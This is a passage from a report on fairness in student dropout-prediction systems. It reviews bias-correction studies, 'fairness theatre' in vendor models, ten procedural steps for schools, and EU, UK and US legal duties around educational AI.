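Another approach is adversarial training, in which a second model tries to guess each student's group from the first model's output, and the developer penalises the first model when the guesses are right. This doesn't always work. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) cites an audit of models trained on data from the maths platform Eedi, in which a socioeconomic bias persisted despite both reweighting and adversarial training.

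### Changing cut-offs or scores afterwards

Suppose a college flags every student whose predicted risk of leaving is at least 30%. In past data, this cut-off missed 20% of the younger students who left and 40% of the older ones. The college can lower the cut-off for older students, say to 22%, so that it misses only 20% of the older leavers too. It would then flag an older student with a 25% risk but not a younger student with the same risk. The lower cut-off also produces more false alarms among older students, so equalising one fairness measure can make another less equal.

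Recalibration changes the scores so that the same score means the same risk in every group. Wisconsin, for example, could have used past graduation rates to correct its dropout scores, so that non-White and White students with an 80% chance of graduating on time all scored 80.

Both methods need each current student's group, and they treat students differently because of it, which the law may not allow.

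### Two studies with opposite results

*Balancing Act* tested several corrections on 215 students in seven Indiana high schools. The researchers trained four models to predict who would score below 3 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement statistics exam. After the first unit review, the uncorrected models had fairly small gaps between racial groups, but they identified only about 32% of at-risk students on average.

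The researchers then copied the records of students from under-represented racial groups to make up for their small numbers. The models became much more accurate, but the gap in flag rates widened. Copying records makes a group larger without changing its failure rate, so there was little reason to expect the gap to narrow. The gain in accuracy is doubtful because the researchers seem to have copied the records before setting aside the test data, so the same student could appear in both the training and test data.

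Separate cut-offs worked better, narrowing the gap in flag rates at every stage of the course. After the first unit review, the gap in the share of at-risk students flagged was about 10 percentage points. Accuracy fell slightly, and the gap in how often flags were correct appeared to grow. Leaving out race changed little.

These results are fragile. A quarter of the original students would be about 54, and only about six of them would be neither White nor Asian. The study's significance tests compare the four models' averages, so they don't account for how much six students can differ by chance.

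Opoku and colleagues had far more data, from 25,690 students at the Open University. They compared reweighting, leaving out the sensitive attribute, applying a correction after training, and adjusting each variable, such as clicks on course pages, until it has the same distribution in every group. Reweighting and adjusting the variables reduced gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. Leaving out the attribute worked best for neighbourhood deprivation.

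The correction after training did worst. For age, deprivation and disability, it lowered accuracy and left larger gaps than the other methods did. This correction, which Pleiss and colleagues developed in 2017, differs from the one in the Indiana study. It keeps scores calibrated by replacing some students' scores, chosen at random, with their group's average. That discards the model's individual predictions for those students, so accuracy is likely to fall.

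A school therefore can't conclude that corrections before training are better or worse than corrections afterwards. The Open University models also used students' total clicks and average marks, apparently from the whole course. A correction that works with that much information may work less well in the fourth week of term.

### The price of hiding a real gap

Some corrections aim to give two groups the same average prediction. Hounzinhin and colleagues give a formula for the smallest increase in average squared error that this can cause when the model can't use the student's group directly:

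minimum extra error = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of all students, Δ is the gap between their average predictions in the best possible model, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the students' other data explain.

For Groups A and B, the gap is 0.20. If each student's group can be predicted perfectly from the other data, R² is 1 and the minimum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.01. This matches the squared change when the model lowers every risk in Group A by 10 percentage points and raises every risk in Group B by 10, since 0.1² = 0.01. If the other data explain only half the variation in group membership, the minimum doubles to 0.02. The model then has to give less weight to facts that are more common in Group A, such as absences, which also changes the predictions for Group B students who miss school.

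In both cases Group A's average predicted risk is now 20%, although 30% of its students will drop out. A school with a fixed cut-off would therefore flag fewer of the students who need help. Hounzinhin and colleagues describe the same problem in tutoring software. If the software overestimates how well the weaker group will do, it offers those students less help, sets exercises that are too hard and ends practice too early.

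They also measured the loss of accuracy in a neural network that predicts students' next answers. Removing the group signal from the network's internal state left most of the gap, because the predictions also depended on the skill being tested. Correcting the predictions themselves removed the gap but raised the average squared error by 0.021. Shifting every prediction in an otherwise ideal model by about 14.5 percentage points would raise the error by the same amount.

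A developer can estimate this loss before using a correction by fitting the correction on one set of students, measuring the loss on a second and checking the result on a third. In five trials on Eedi data, the final loss fell within the predicted range every time, though the ranges were wide. The correction also narrowed the gap for new classes in four of the five trials. On another maths platform, ASSISTments, the method gave no estimate for new schools because the data contained too little information about which group students belonged to.

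A smaller gap between groups can also hide levelling down, where at least one group is made worse off. In a simulation of a tutor, setting a minimum level of knowledge for each group guarded against this, and giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well. The tutor's goal and the amount of help available mattered more than whether its model contained the group signal.

The argument depends on the gap being real. If a test understates English learners' ability, removing the part of the gap caused by the test makes predictions more accurate.

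### Six corrections to a sealed model

Colleges that buy predictions from a vendor usually have to correct them after the model is trained, because the vendor controls it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey and colleagues tested how well such corrections work. They took 168,550 first-semester student records from the Ontario college and used half to train a replica of its early warning system. To match a college's position, they then corrected the replica's predictions without inspecting or retraining it. The corrections used its scores and students' groups and past results. One also used other student data to build an approximation of the replica.

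The researchers set up the corrections on a quarter of the records and tested them on the remaining 42,138. Each cell of the table shows the share of unsuccessful students whom the system missed, followed by the share of successful students who got a false alarm.

| Correction | Women | Men | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% / 3% | 41% / 7% | 44% / 8% | 56% / 2% |
| One new cut-off for everyone (GetFair) | 61% / 2% | 45% / 5% | 50% / 5% | 56% / 2% |
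| Recalibration by group (decoupled classifiers) | 56% / 3% | 41% / 7% | 44% / 8% | 56% / 2% |
| Relabelling uncertain cases by group (reject option) | 50% / 6% | 34% / 11% | 38% / 12% | 58% / 2% |
| Reversing predictions with high "bias scores" (MBS) | 84% / <1% | 73% / <1% | 44% / 8% | 55% / 2% |
| Replacing predictions that seem to depend on group (bias mitigation) | 56% / 3% | 41% / 7% | 44% / 8% | 77% / 1% |
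| Predicting success for half of each group (GBCP) | 12% / 41% | 12% / 37% | 16% / 37% | 9% / 50% |

No correction clearly reduced both kinds of error for any of these groups. Most of the corrections add no information about students, so they can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

Recalibrating by group changed no predictions for gender or residency and only 23 for age, because scores near the cut-off already meant about the same in each group. McConvey and colleagues had suggested recalibration as a remedy in their April audit.

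MBS produced the most misleading result. It had to reduce the gender gap in the share of successful students it predicted correctly to 5 percentage points or less, and it did so by taking 4,842 students off the list. The paper's rates imply that about 3,400 of them did not complete their programmes. A dashboard that tracked only false alarms would show near-perfect equality, even though the college now missed 84% of the women and 73% of the men who needed help.

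The gap between women and men had been only 3.5 points before the correction, already within the limit. MBS probably made such large changes, removing the flags of thousands of other students, because of errors among the students whose gender was unknown. The test data contained only 42 of them, and the model had wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 who succeeded.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that make dashboard figures look fairer while the model's errors about students stay as bad or get worse. They don't use it to accuse colleges of deliberate deception, and they don't apply it to corrections that change almost nothing, because those don't improve the dashboard either.

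### When the smaller group is ahead

The reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap between domestic and international students. As the researchers had set them up, both methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and gave its members more favourable predictions. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students.

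A favourable prediction takes a student off the adviser's list, whereas in hiring or lending it may get an applicant a job or a loan. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and roughly four in five of those students did not complete.

The researchers then reran both methods, treating the group least often predicted to succeed as the disadvantaged one. The reject option now narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16 percentage points to 9. But it missed 50% of unsuccessful domestic students, up from 44%, because it took more of them off the list. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its other settings worked only for a minority.

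The group-size rule was a choice in these versions of the methods, and a college could replace it with its own judgment about which students need help. The college could also catch the mistake without seeing inside the model by counting missed students in each group before and after the correction.

GBCP missed the fewest students, but it flagged about half of all students, partly because the researchers set a target of 50%. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Separate cut-offs that flagged, for example, 15% of each group would fit the advisers' time much better, but they would still ignore real differences in need.

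The study covers one college and uses a replica of a vendor's system. The researchers could not compare the replica's predictions with the real system's, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. They also had no data on race or disability and corrected for one characteristic at a time, so the results can't show what happens to, for example, older international women.

### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

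Software can also abstain, giving no label when a prediction is too uncertain and passing the case to a person. Wu and colleagues tested this in their Open University study by ranking predictions by how far the predicted risk was from 50% and setting aside the least certain. The more cases they set aside, the fewer errors the model made on the rest.

Abstaining is different from flagging the students at highest risk. The prediction is least certain for a student with a 50% risk of withdrawing, but that risk is nearly twice the 26% withdrawal rate in the test data. An adviser therefore has good reason to call that student, even though the software should not label them.

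In *When Should Educational AI Stay Silent?*, Gautam and Katuwal Chhetri report results for a similar rule. Their model labels Open University students "at risk" if their chance of failing or withdrawing is at least 80% and "safe" if it is at most 20%, and it refers everyone in between to a person. The table shows what their results imply for about 6,500 test students.

| Risks referred to a person | Students referred | Errors among the rest | Error rate among the rest |
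|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,297 | 20% |
| 40% to 60% | about 1,000 | about 820 | 15% |
| 20% to 80% | about 3,080 | 252 | 7% |

With the wide band, the model referred 3,080 students to staff. False alarms fell from 577 to 75, and missed students from 720 to 177. The model did not correct the other 1,045 errors, which are among the students it referred. If staff judged those students no better than the model did, the total number of errors would stay the same.

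Reviewing the narrow band uses staff time more efficiently, because the model would have been wrong about nearly half of the students in it, compared with a third of those in the wide band. A college that can review only 1,000 students should start with the narrow band. The reviewer also needs information that the model lacked.

Abstaining does not help students for whom the model makes a confident but wrong prediction. The 177 missed students all had a predicted risk of 20% or less, so nobody would review them. Gautam and Katuwal Chhetri did not test whether the model abstains more often for some groups. If it does, students in those groups might get more personal attention or wait longer for help.

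### The same support for different students

Corrections are most useful when they fix a known fault, such as scores that mean different things in different groups. They still use the recorded outcome as it stands, so the Ontario college couldn't use one to find out which of its "unsuccessful" students failed and which transferred elsewhere.

A correction also does not create more support. Suppose a college has 100 tutoring places and tutoring prevents 5 failures for every 100 students tutored. If a correction moves 20 places from one group to another and tutoring works equally well for both, the first group has one more failure, the second has one fewer, and tutoring still prevents 5 in total. That may be fairer, but the college would need more places or better tutoring to prevent more failures.

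If the support harms students, as extra reading help apparently did for some American first-graders, flagging students more fairly only spreads the harm more evenly across groups. A college can't tell whether its support is harmful from the model's error rates, even if they are equal for every group.

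## Rules and procedures for institutions

Schools and colleges can avoid many of these mistakes by checking their plans before acting on a group pattern or a flag. Suppose 30% of a college's evening students fail first-year statistics, compared with 18% of its day students, and a dean proposes a compulsory study-skills course for all 400 evening students. The table gives these invented results in more detail.

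| | Evening students | Of whom failed | Day students | Of whom failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the first assignment | 80 | 72 (90%) | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Handed it in | 320 | 48 (15%) | 960 | 144 (15%) |
| Total | 400 | 120 (30%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

### Ten steps before acting

1. Name the decision, the support and the person responsible for it. The dean's course would take time from 280 evening students who would have passed anyway, whereas optional tutoring would not. This step also prevents lists that nobody knows how to use, as in Wisconsin. It is one of the recommendations in Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics*, which the British education-technology charity published in 2015.

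2. Check that the outcome you predict is the need you can meet. If evening students fail because their work shifts clash with the exam, a study-skills course won't help them. McConvey and colleagues cite critics who argue that a student's likelihood of dropping out is not a reliable sign of needing help.

3. Look at the distribution within each group as well as the average. In the table, evening and day students with the same record fail equally often. The whole gap comes from the larger share of evening students who miss the first assignment, so the dean's course would treat 320 students as weak because of their classmates. Wainer's work on Simpson's paradox makes the case for this step.

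4. Measure again near the cut-off. If the college also wants to help students with low marks on the first assignment, it should give those close to the line a second short exercise, so that fewer flags depend on one bad day. The testing standards that three American professional associations publish jointly say that a major decision about a student should not rest on a single test score.

5. Compare errors between groups, with a margin of error. If the college contacted everyone who missed the first assignment, it would overlook 40% of the evening students who fail and 80% of the day students who fail. The margin of error on that 40-point gap is about 10 points, so chance doesn't explain it, and the college needs another way to find struggling day students. Baker and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both recommend checks of this kind.

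6. Compare the software with a simple rule, and with support for a whole class or school. Of the 120 students who missed the assignment, 108 failed. A risk model that also named 120 students could find at most 12 more, so the college might be paying for very little. Perdomo and colleagues made this comparison in Wisconsin. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told García Mathewson that using aggregate data, where it is enough, also protects students' privacy and civil rights.

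7. Try the support with a comparison group, as TASO's university trials did. The college could phone a random 60 of the 120 students. A 20-point fall in failures would probably show up, but a 10-point fall probably would not, because the margin of error is about 13 points. Without a comparison group, the college could mistake regression to the mean for success.

8. Let students see the label and the facts behind it, and contest both. A student whose upload failed could then clear her name in a minute. Jisc thinks students should normally be able to see their labels. It lets a college withhold an analysis that might harm a student, under a published policy, but the college must still show students their data on request.

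9. Set an expiry date. The flag could end once the student has handed in the next two assignments, and at the end of the year in any case, so that one bad autumn does not follow the student for years. Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo proposed expiry dates for student data in 2013, because a record describes a student only at one point in time.

10. Forbid disciplinary and police use in writing, to prevent another list like the one in Pasco County. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) proposes that states ban or strictly limit predictive policing and police-derived analytics in schools. A school's own rule should also cover data going the other way, from the school to the police.

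A college need not complete all ten steps before it emails a reminder about an assignment, but it should require more of the steps for decisions that can do a student more harm.

### Codes of practice and the obligation to act

In a 2013 paper that is one of the field's best-known statements of principle, Slade and Prinsloo argued that students should help decide how a university uses their data, that no dataset captures everything behind a student's success, and that universities still cannot ignore the data they have. The Open University, where Slade worked, became one of the first universities to publish an ethics policy for learning analytics in 2014. Prinsloo and Slade's *Ethics and Learning Analytics*, a chapter in the Society for Learning Analytics Research's handbook, traces how their views developed amid growing concern about surveillance and the unintended effects of algorithms.

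The Jisc code is more practical. *Developing a Code of Practice for Learning Analytics* (Sclater, 2016) reports that Jisc wrote it because ethical and legal objections were holding the field back and could deny students useful help. Universities have built on it, including Teesside University, whose *Learner Analytics Code of Practice* (2022) draws on it directly. Under the Jisc code, a college should normally ask for a student's consent before a personal intervention, record its predictions so that someone can audit them, and review whether its interventions work. But the code sets no limit on error rates and no penalty for a college that ignores it.

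Jisc requires consent for the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which could also interfere with step 5. If struggling students refuse consent more often than others, a check for bias will leave out many of the students who most need it.

A college that knows a student is likely to fail may have an obligation to act. In a 2017 paper, Prinsloo and Slade called this the obligation to act and based it on a university's responsibility for teaching and for its students' chances of success. They also described how tight budgets, responsibilities scattered across departments, and at-risk students who don't respond to offers of help make it hard to meet. Jisc warns that an institution may also have a legal duty to intervene, which could override some privacy restrictions.

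English courts have held a university liable for not acting on what its staff knew, though the case did not involve analytics. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol with severe social anxiety, died by suicide in 2018. A county court found that the university had broken disability law by not adjusting her oral assessments, and the High Court upheld that decision in 2024. The High Court did not decide whether universities owe students a general duty of care.

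A risk score is a weaker basis for a duty to act than a known disability, because it does not show that the available support would help. A strict duty could also backfire, since a college could avoid it by not looking at its data. It would be more workable to require colleges to decide in advance which signs call for action and to record every case they could not handle. If staff can phone only 80 of the 120 students who missed an assignment, the college should include the other 40 in next year's budget request.

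### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding on admission or assigning students to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes (including to steer a student's learning), assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples.

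| Software | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for each student | Yes |
| Recommends a special-education placement | Yes |
| Proposes marks that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Adapts materials for a dyslexic student without informing grades | No |
| Analyses trends in how many students continue their education | No |

The Commission gives no example of a dropout score. A score that puts students in a remedial class seems to count as high-risk. One that only prompts an adviser to phone a student is harder to classify, because it may affect the student's education without evaluating what the student has learned. The law firm Freshfields reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as ruling out human involvement as a way to escape high-risk status. On that reading, having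 an adviser approve each decision would not exempt a score.

Most duties fall on the vendor, which must manage risks, check its data, document the system and put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a school that uses the system must:

- follow the vendor's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
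- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell students that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them

Public institutions, and private ones that provide a public service, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists what the assessment must cover, including the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, and the arrangements for complaints. These requirements overlap with several of the ten steps, but they do not require a school to show that its support helps students.

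Under the same text, a school that buys a low-risk product and changes its purpose to a high-risk one takes on the vendor's duties. For example, a college that bought software to study enrolment trends and then used it to place students in classes could become legally responsible for the conformity assessment.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other uses on the same list, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system in use before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Many vendors retrain their models every year, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change.

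The 2026 amendments also make audits easier by allowing schools to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Schools may do this only if other data are not enough, and they must strictly control access and deletion. They do not have to check for bias.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that since February 2025, schools may not use AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also gives people the right to complain to a national authority and to get an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

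### Automated decisions and British guidance

European data protection law covers some decisions that the AI Act may not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but in most of these cases people can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in a credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a college whose advisers nearly always follow a vendor's score.

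The United Kingdom loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows fully automated decisions in more cases, with tighter limits for sensitive data, provided that people are told about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The Equality Act 2010 also covers unintended discrimination, so a British school needs a good reason for a neutral-looking rule that puts a group such as disabled pupils at a disadvantage.

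The Department for Education's guidance for English schools treats AI mainly as a tool for writing and planning, and leaves schools and their staff responsible for what they produce with it. Its attendance guidance is more relevant to early warning. Schools must analyse absence data to find pupils and groups who need support, and a pupil who misses 10% of sessions counts as persistently absent. Any parent can check this fixed rule, although it has the same weakness as any other cut-off.

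### Civil rights and student privacy in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, federal regulations also covered "disparate impact", in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations in December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Education did the same on 24 July 2026 (*Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations*, 2026). The education department also withdrew 1979 guidelines against discrimination in vocational education (*Rescinding Guidelines for Eliminating Discrimination and Denial of Services*, 2026).

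Intentional discrimination remains illegal. But Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) explain in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* that individuals have not been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling. Federal investigations were therefore the main way to enforce the disparate impact rule, and the Education Department has now given up that power. In the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), 60 organisations called for its return.

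The U.S. Department of Education argued that the old rule let demographic data alone prove a violation and so pushed schools towards racial balancing. Its concern about the data is reasonable, since different base rates can produce unequal false-alarm rates even in a model with no other fault. But under the old rule, a school could defend a practice by showing that it met an educational need and that no fairer alternative would work as well. Schools now have less legal reason to collect good evidence on those questions through an audit, a comparison with a simpler rule and a trial of the support.

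Using race to decide how to treat students is legally risky, even when the aim is to help them. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told García Mathewson that government use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Even if preventing dropout counts as a compelling interest, a system like Wisconsin's is hard to defend because it may not have raised graduation rates. Separate cut-offs by race would face the same test. Comparing a model's errors by race is much safer because it does not by itself change how a school treats students.

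Complaints can also take a long time to resolve. According to the National Education Association's *NEA Biweekly Legal Rundown* (2025), the education department had a backlog of over 25,000 discrimination complaints in December 2025, when it ordered back to work about 250 civil rights staff it had tried to lay off.

The main federal privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), lets parents inspect a child's education records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. A risk score on a named student's file probably counts as an education record. A family could use FERPA to fix a wrong absence count, but probably not to overturn a score the software calculated from correct data. The law also lets schools share records with a vendor without consent if the vendor does work for the school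 under the school's control.

State AI laws fill few of these gaps. According to Knox, most only require agencies and districts to write their own policies, while Oklahoma prohibits using AI as the primary basis for decisions on grades, promotion or retention. Even Oklahoma's limit does not clearly cover dropout flags or tutoring lists.

### Buying a model that the vendor keeps secret

Vendors usually control a model's inputs, training data, internal settings and definition of success. McConvey and colleagues point out that advisers then act on scores they did not help shape, and students are affected by errors they cannot see or contest. The Ontario study showed that correcting the scores afterwards does little to change this.

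A college can still count the errors itself if it has every student's score and later results. Before signing, it should ask for:

- every student's score, with the date and the version of the model, in a form the college can keep
- the exact outcome the model predicts and a full list of its inputs
- error rates by group at the cut-off the college will use, with the number of students behind each rate
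- a test account in which staff can change one fact about an invented student and see how the score moves
- notice before the vendor changes the model, and a right to stop using it
- a ban on other uses of student data, and deletion when the contract ends

Disclosing a model's inputs is useful even if the weights stay secret, as they do in Nevada, because students cannot correct errors in data they do not know the model uses.

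The Federation of American Scientists says many districts lack the capacity to judge vendors' claims or bargain over bias and privacy, and mentions a Los Angeles contract with a start-up that misused student data. In its memo, J.B. Branch proposes that states set common purchasing rules, require an impact assessment for high-risk systems, help districts with technical work and hold vendors accountable. Branch also calls for continued monitoring after purchase, a procedure for handling incidents, and training for superintendents. Most districts already run a privacy check before they buy, and they could add Knox's proposed bias test to it.

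The memo came out six weeks before the education department dropped the disparate impact standard. Branch had described biased historical data as a legal risk for schools under federal civil rights law. That risk is now smaller for racial bias, so the purchasing rules matter more, because a contract can require an audit that federal regulations no longer encourage.

### Cost, delay and deference to the score

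The strongest practical objection comes from small schools, which have too few students to carry out step 5 on their own. If 40 students leave a school each year and a model misses 40% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 15 percentage points, and dividing the students into groups makes it larger. A state agency or vendor could pool data from many schools, but the result might not hold for a school with unusual students. A simple attendance rule and a good counsellor may serve a small school better than software it cannot check.

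Caution can also deprive students of help. If phone calls really cut failures by 20 percentage points, then in a trial that left out 60 students, 12 who could have passed would fail. That is a serious harm, but the trial causes it only if the college could have phoned all 120 students. If staff have time for only 60 calls, choosing students by lot doesn't reduce the number who get help, and the college can learn whether to hire more callers.

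Almost every law and code relies on human review, yet people may defer to a score. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He warned that such policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found more hopeful evidence at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

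The hotline staff could judge the score against the call itself and other records. An adviser who sees only a red label and a name has no evidence to judge the label against. A school that wants advisers to meaningfully review scores should have them look at recent work or talk to the student before seeing the score. It should also track how often advisers overrule the score, because if they never do, the review is probably adding nothing.

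No trial seems to have compared students at colleges that follow a code of practice with those at colleges that do not, and the EU's duties for schools have not yet begun. The evidence for particular steps is better. Comparison groups have shown that some support had no effect, and early warnings with a second chance helped Danish students near the cut-off. A state could test whether the steps work together by introducing them first in randomly chosen districts, much as researchers did with the warning system in the Midwest.
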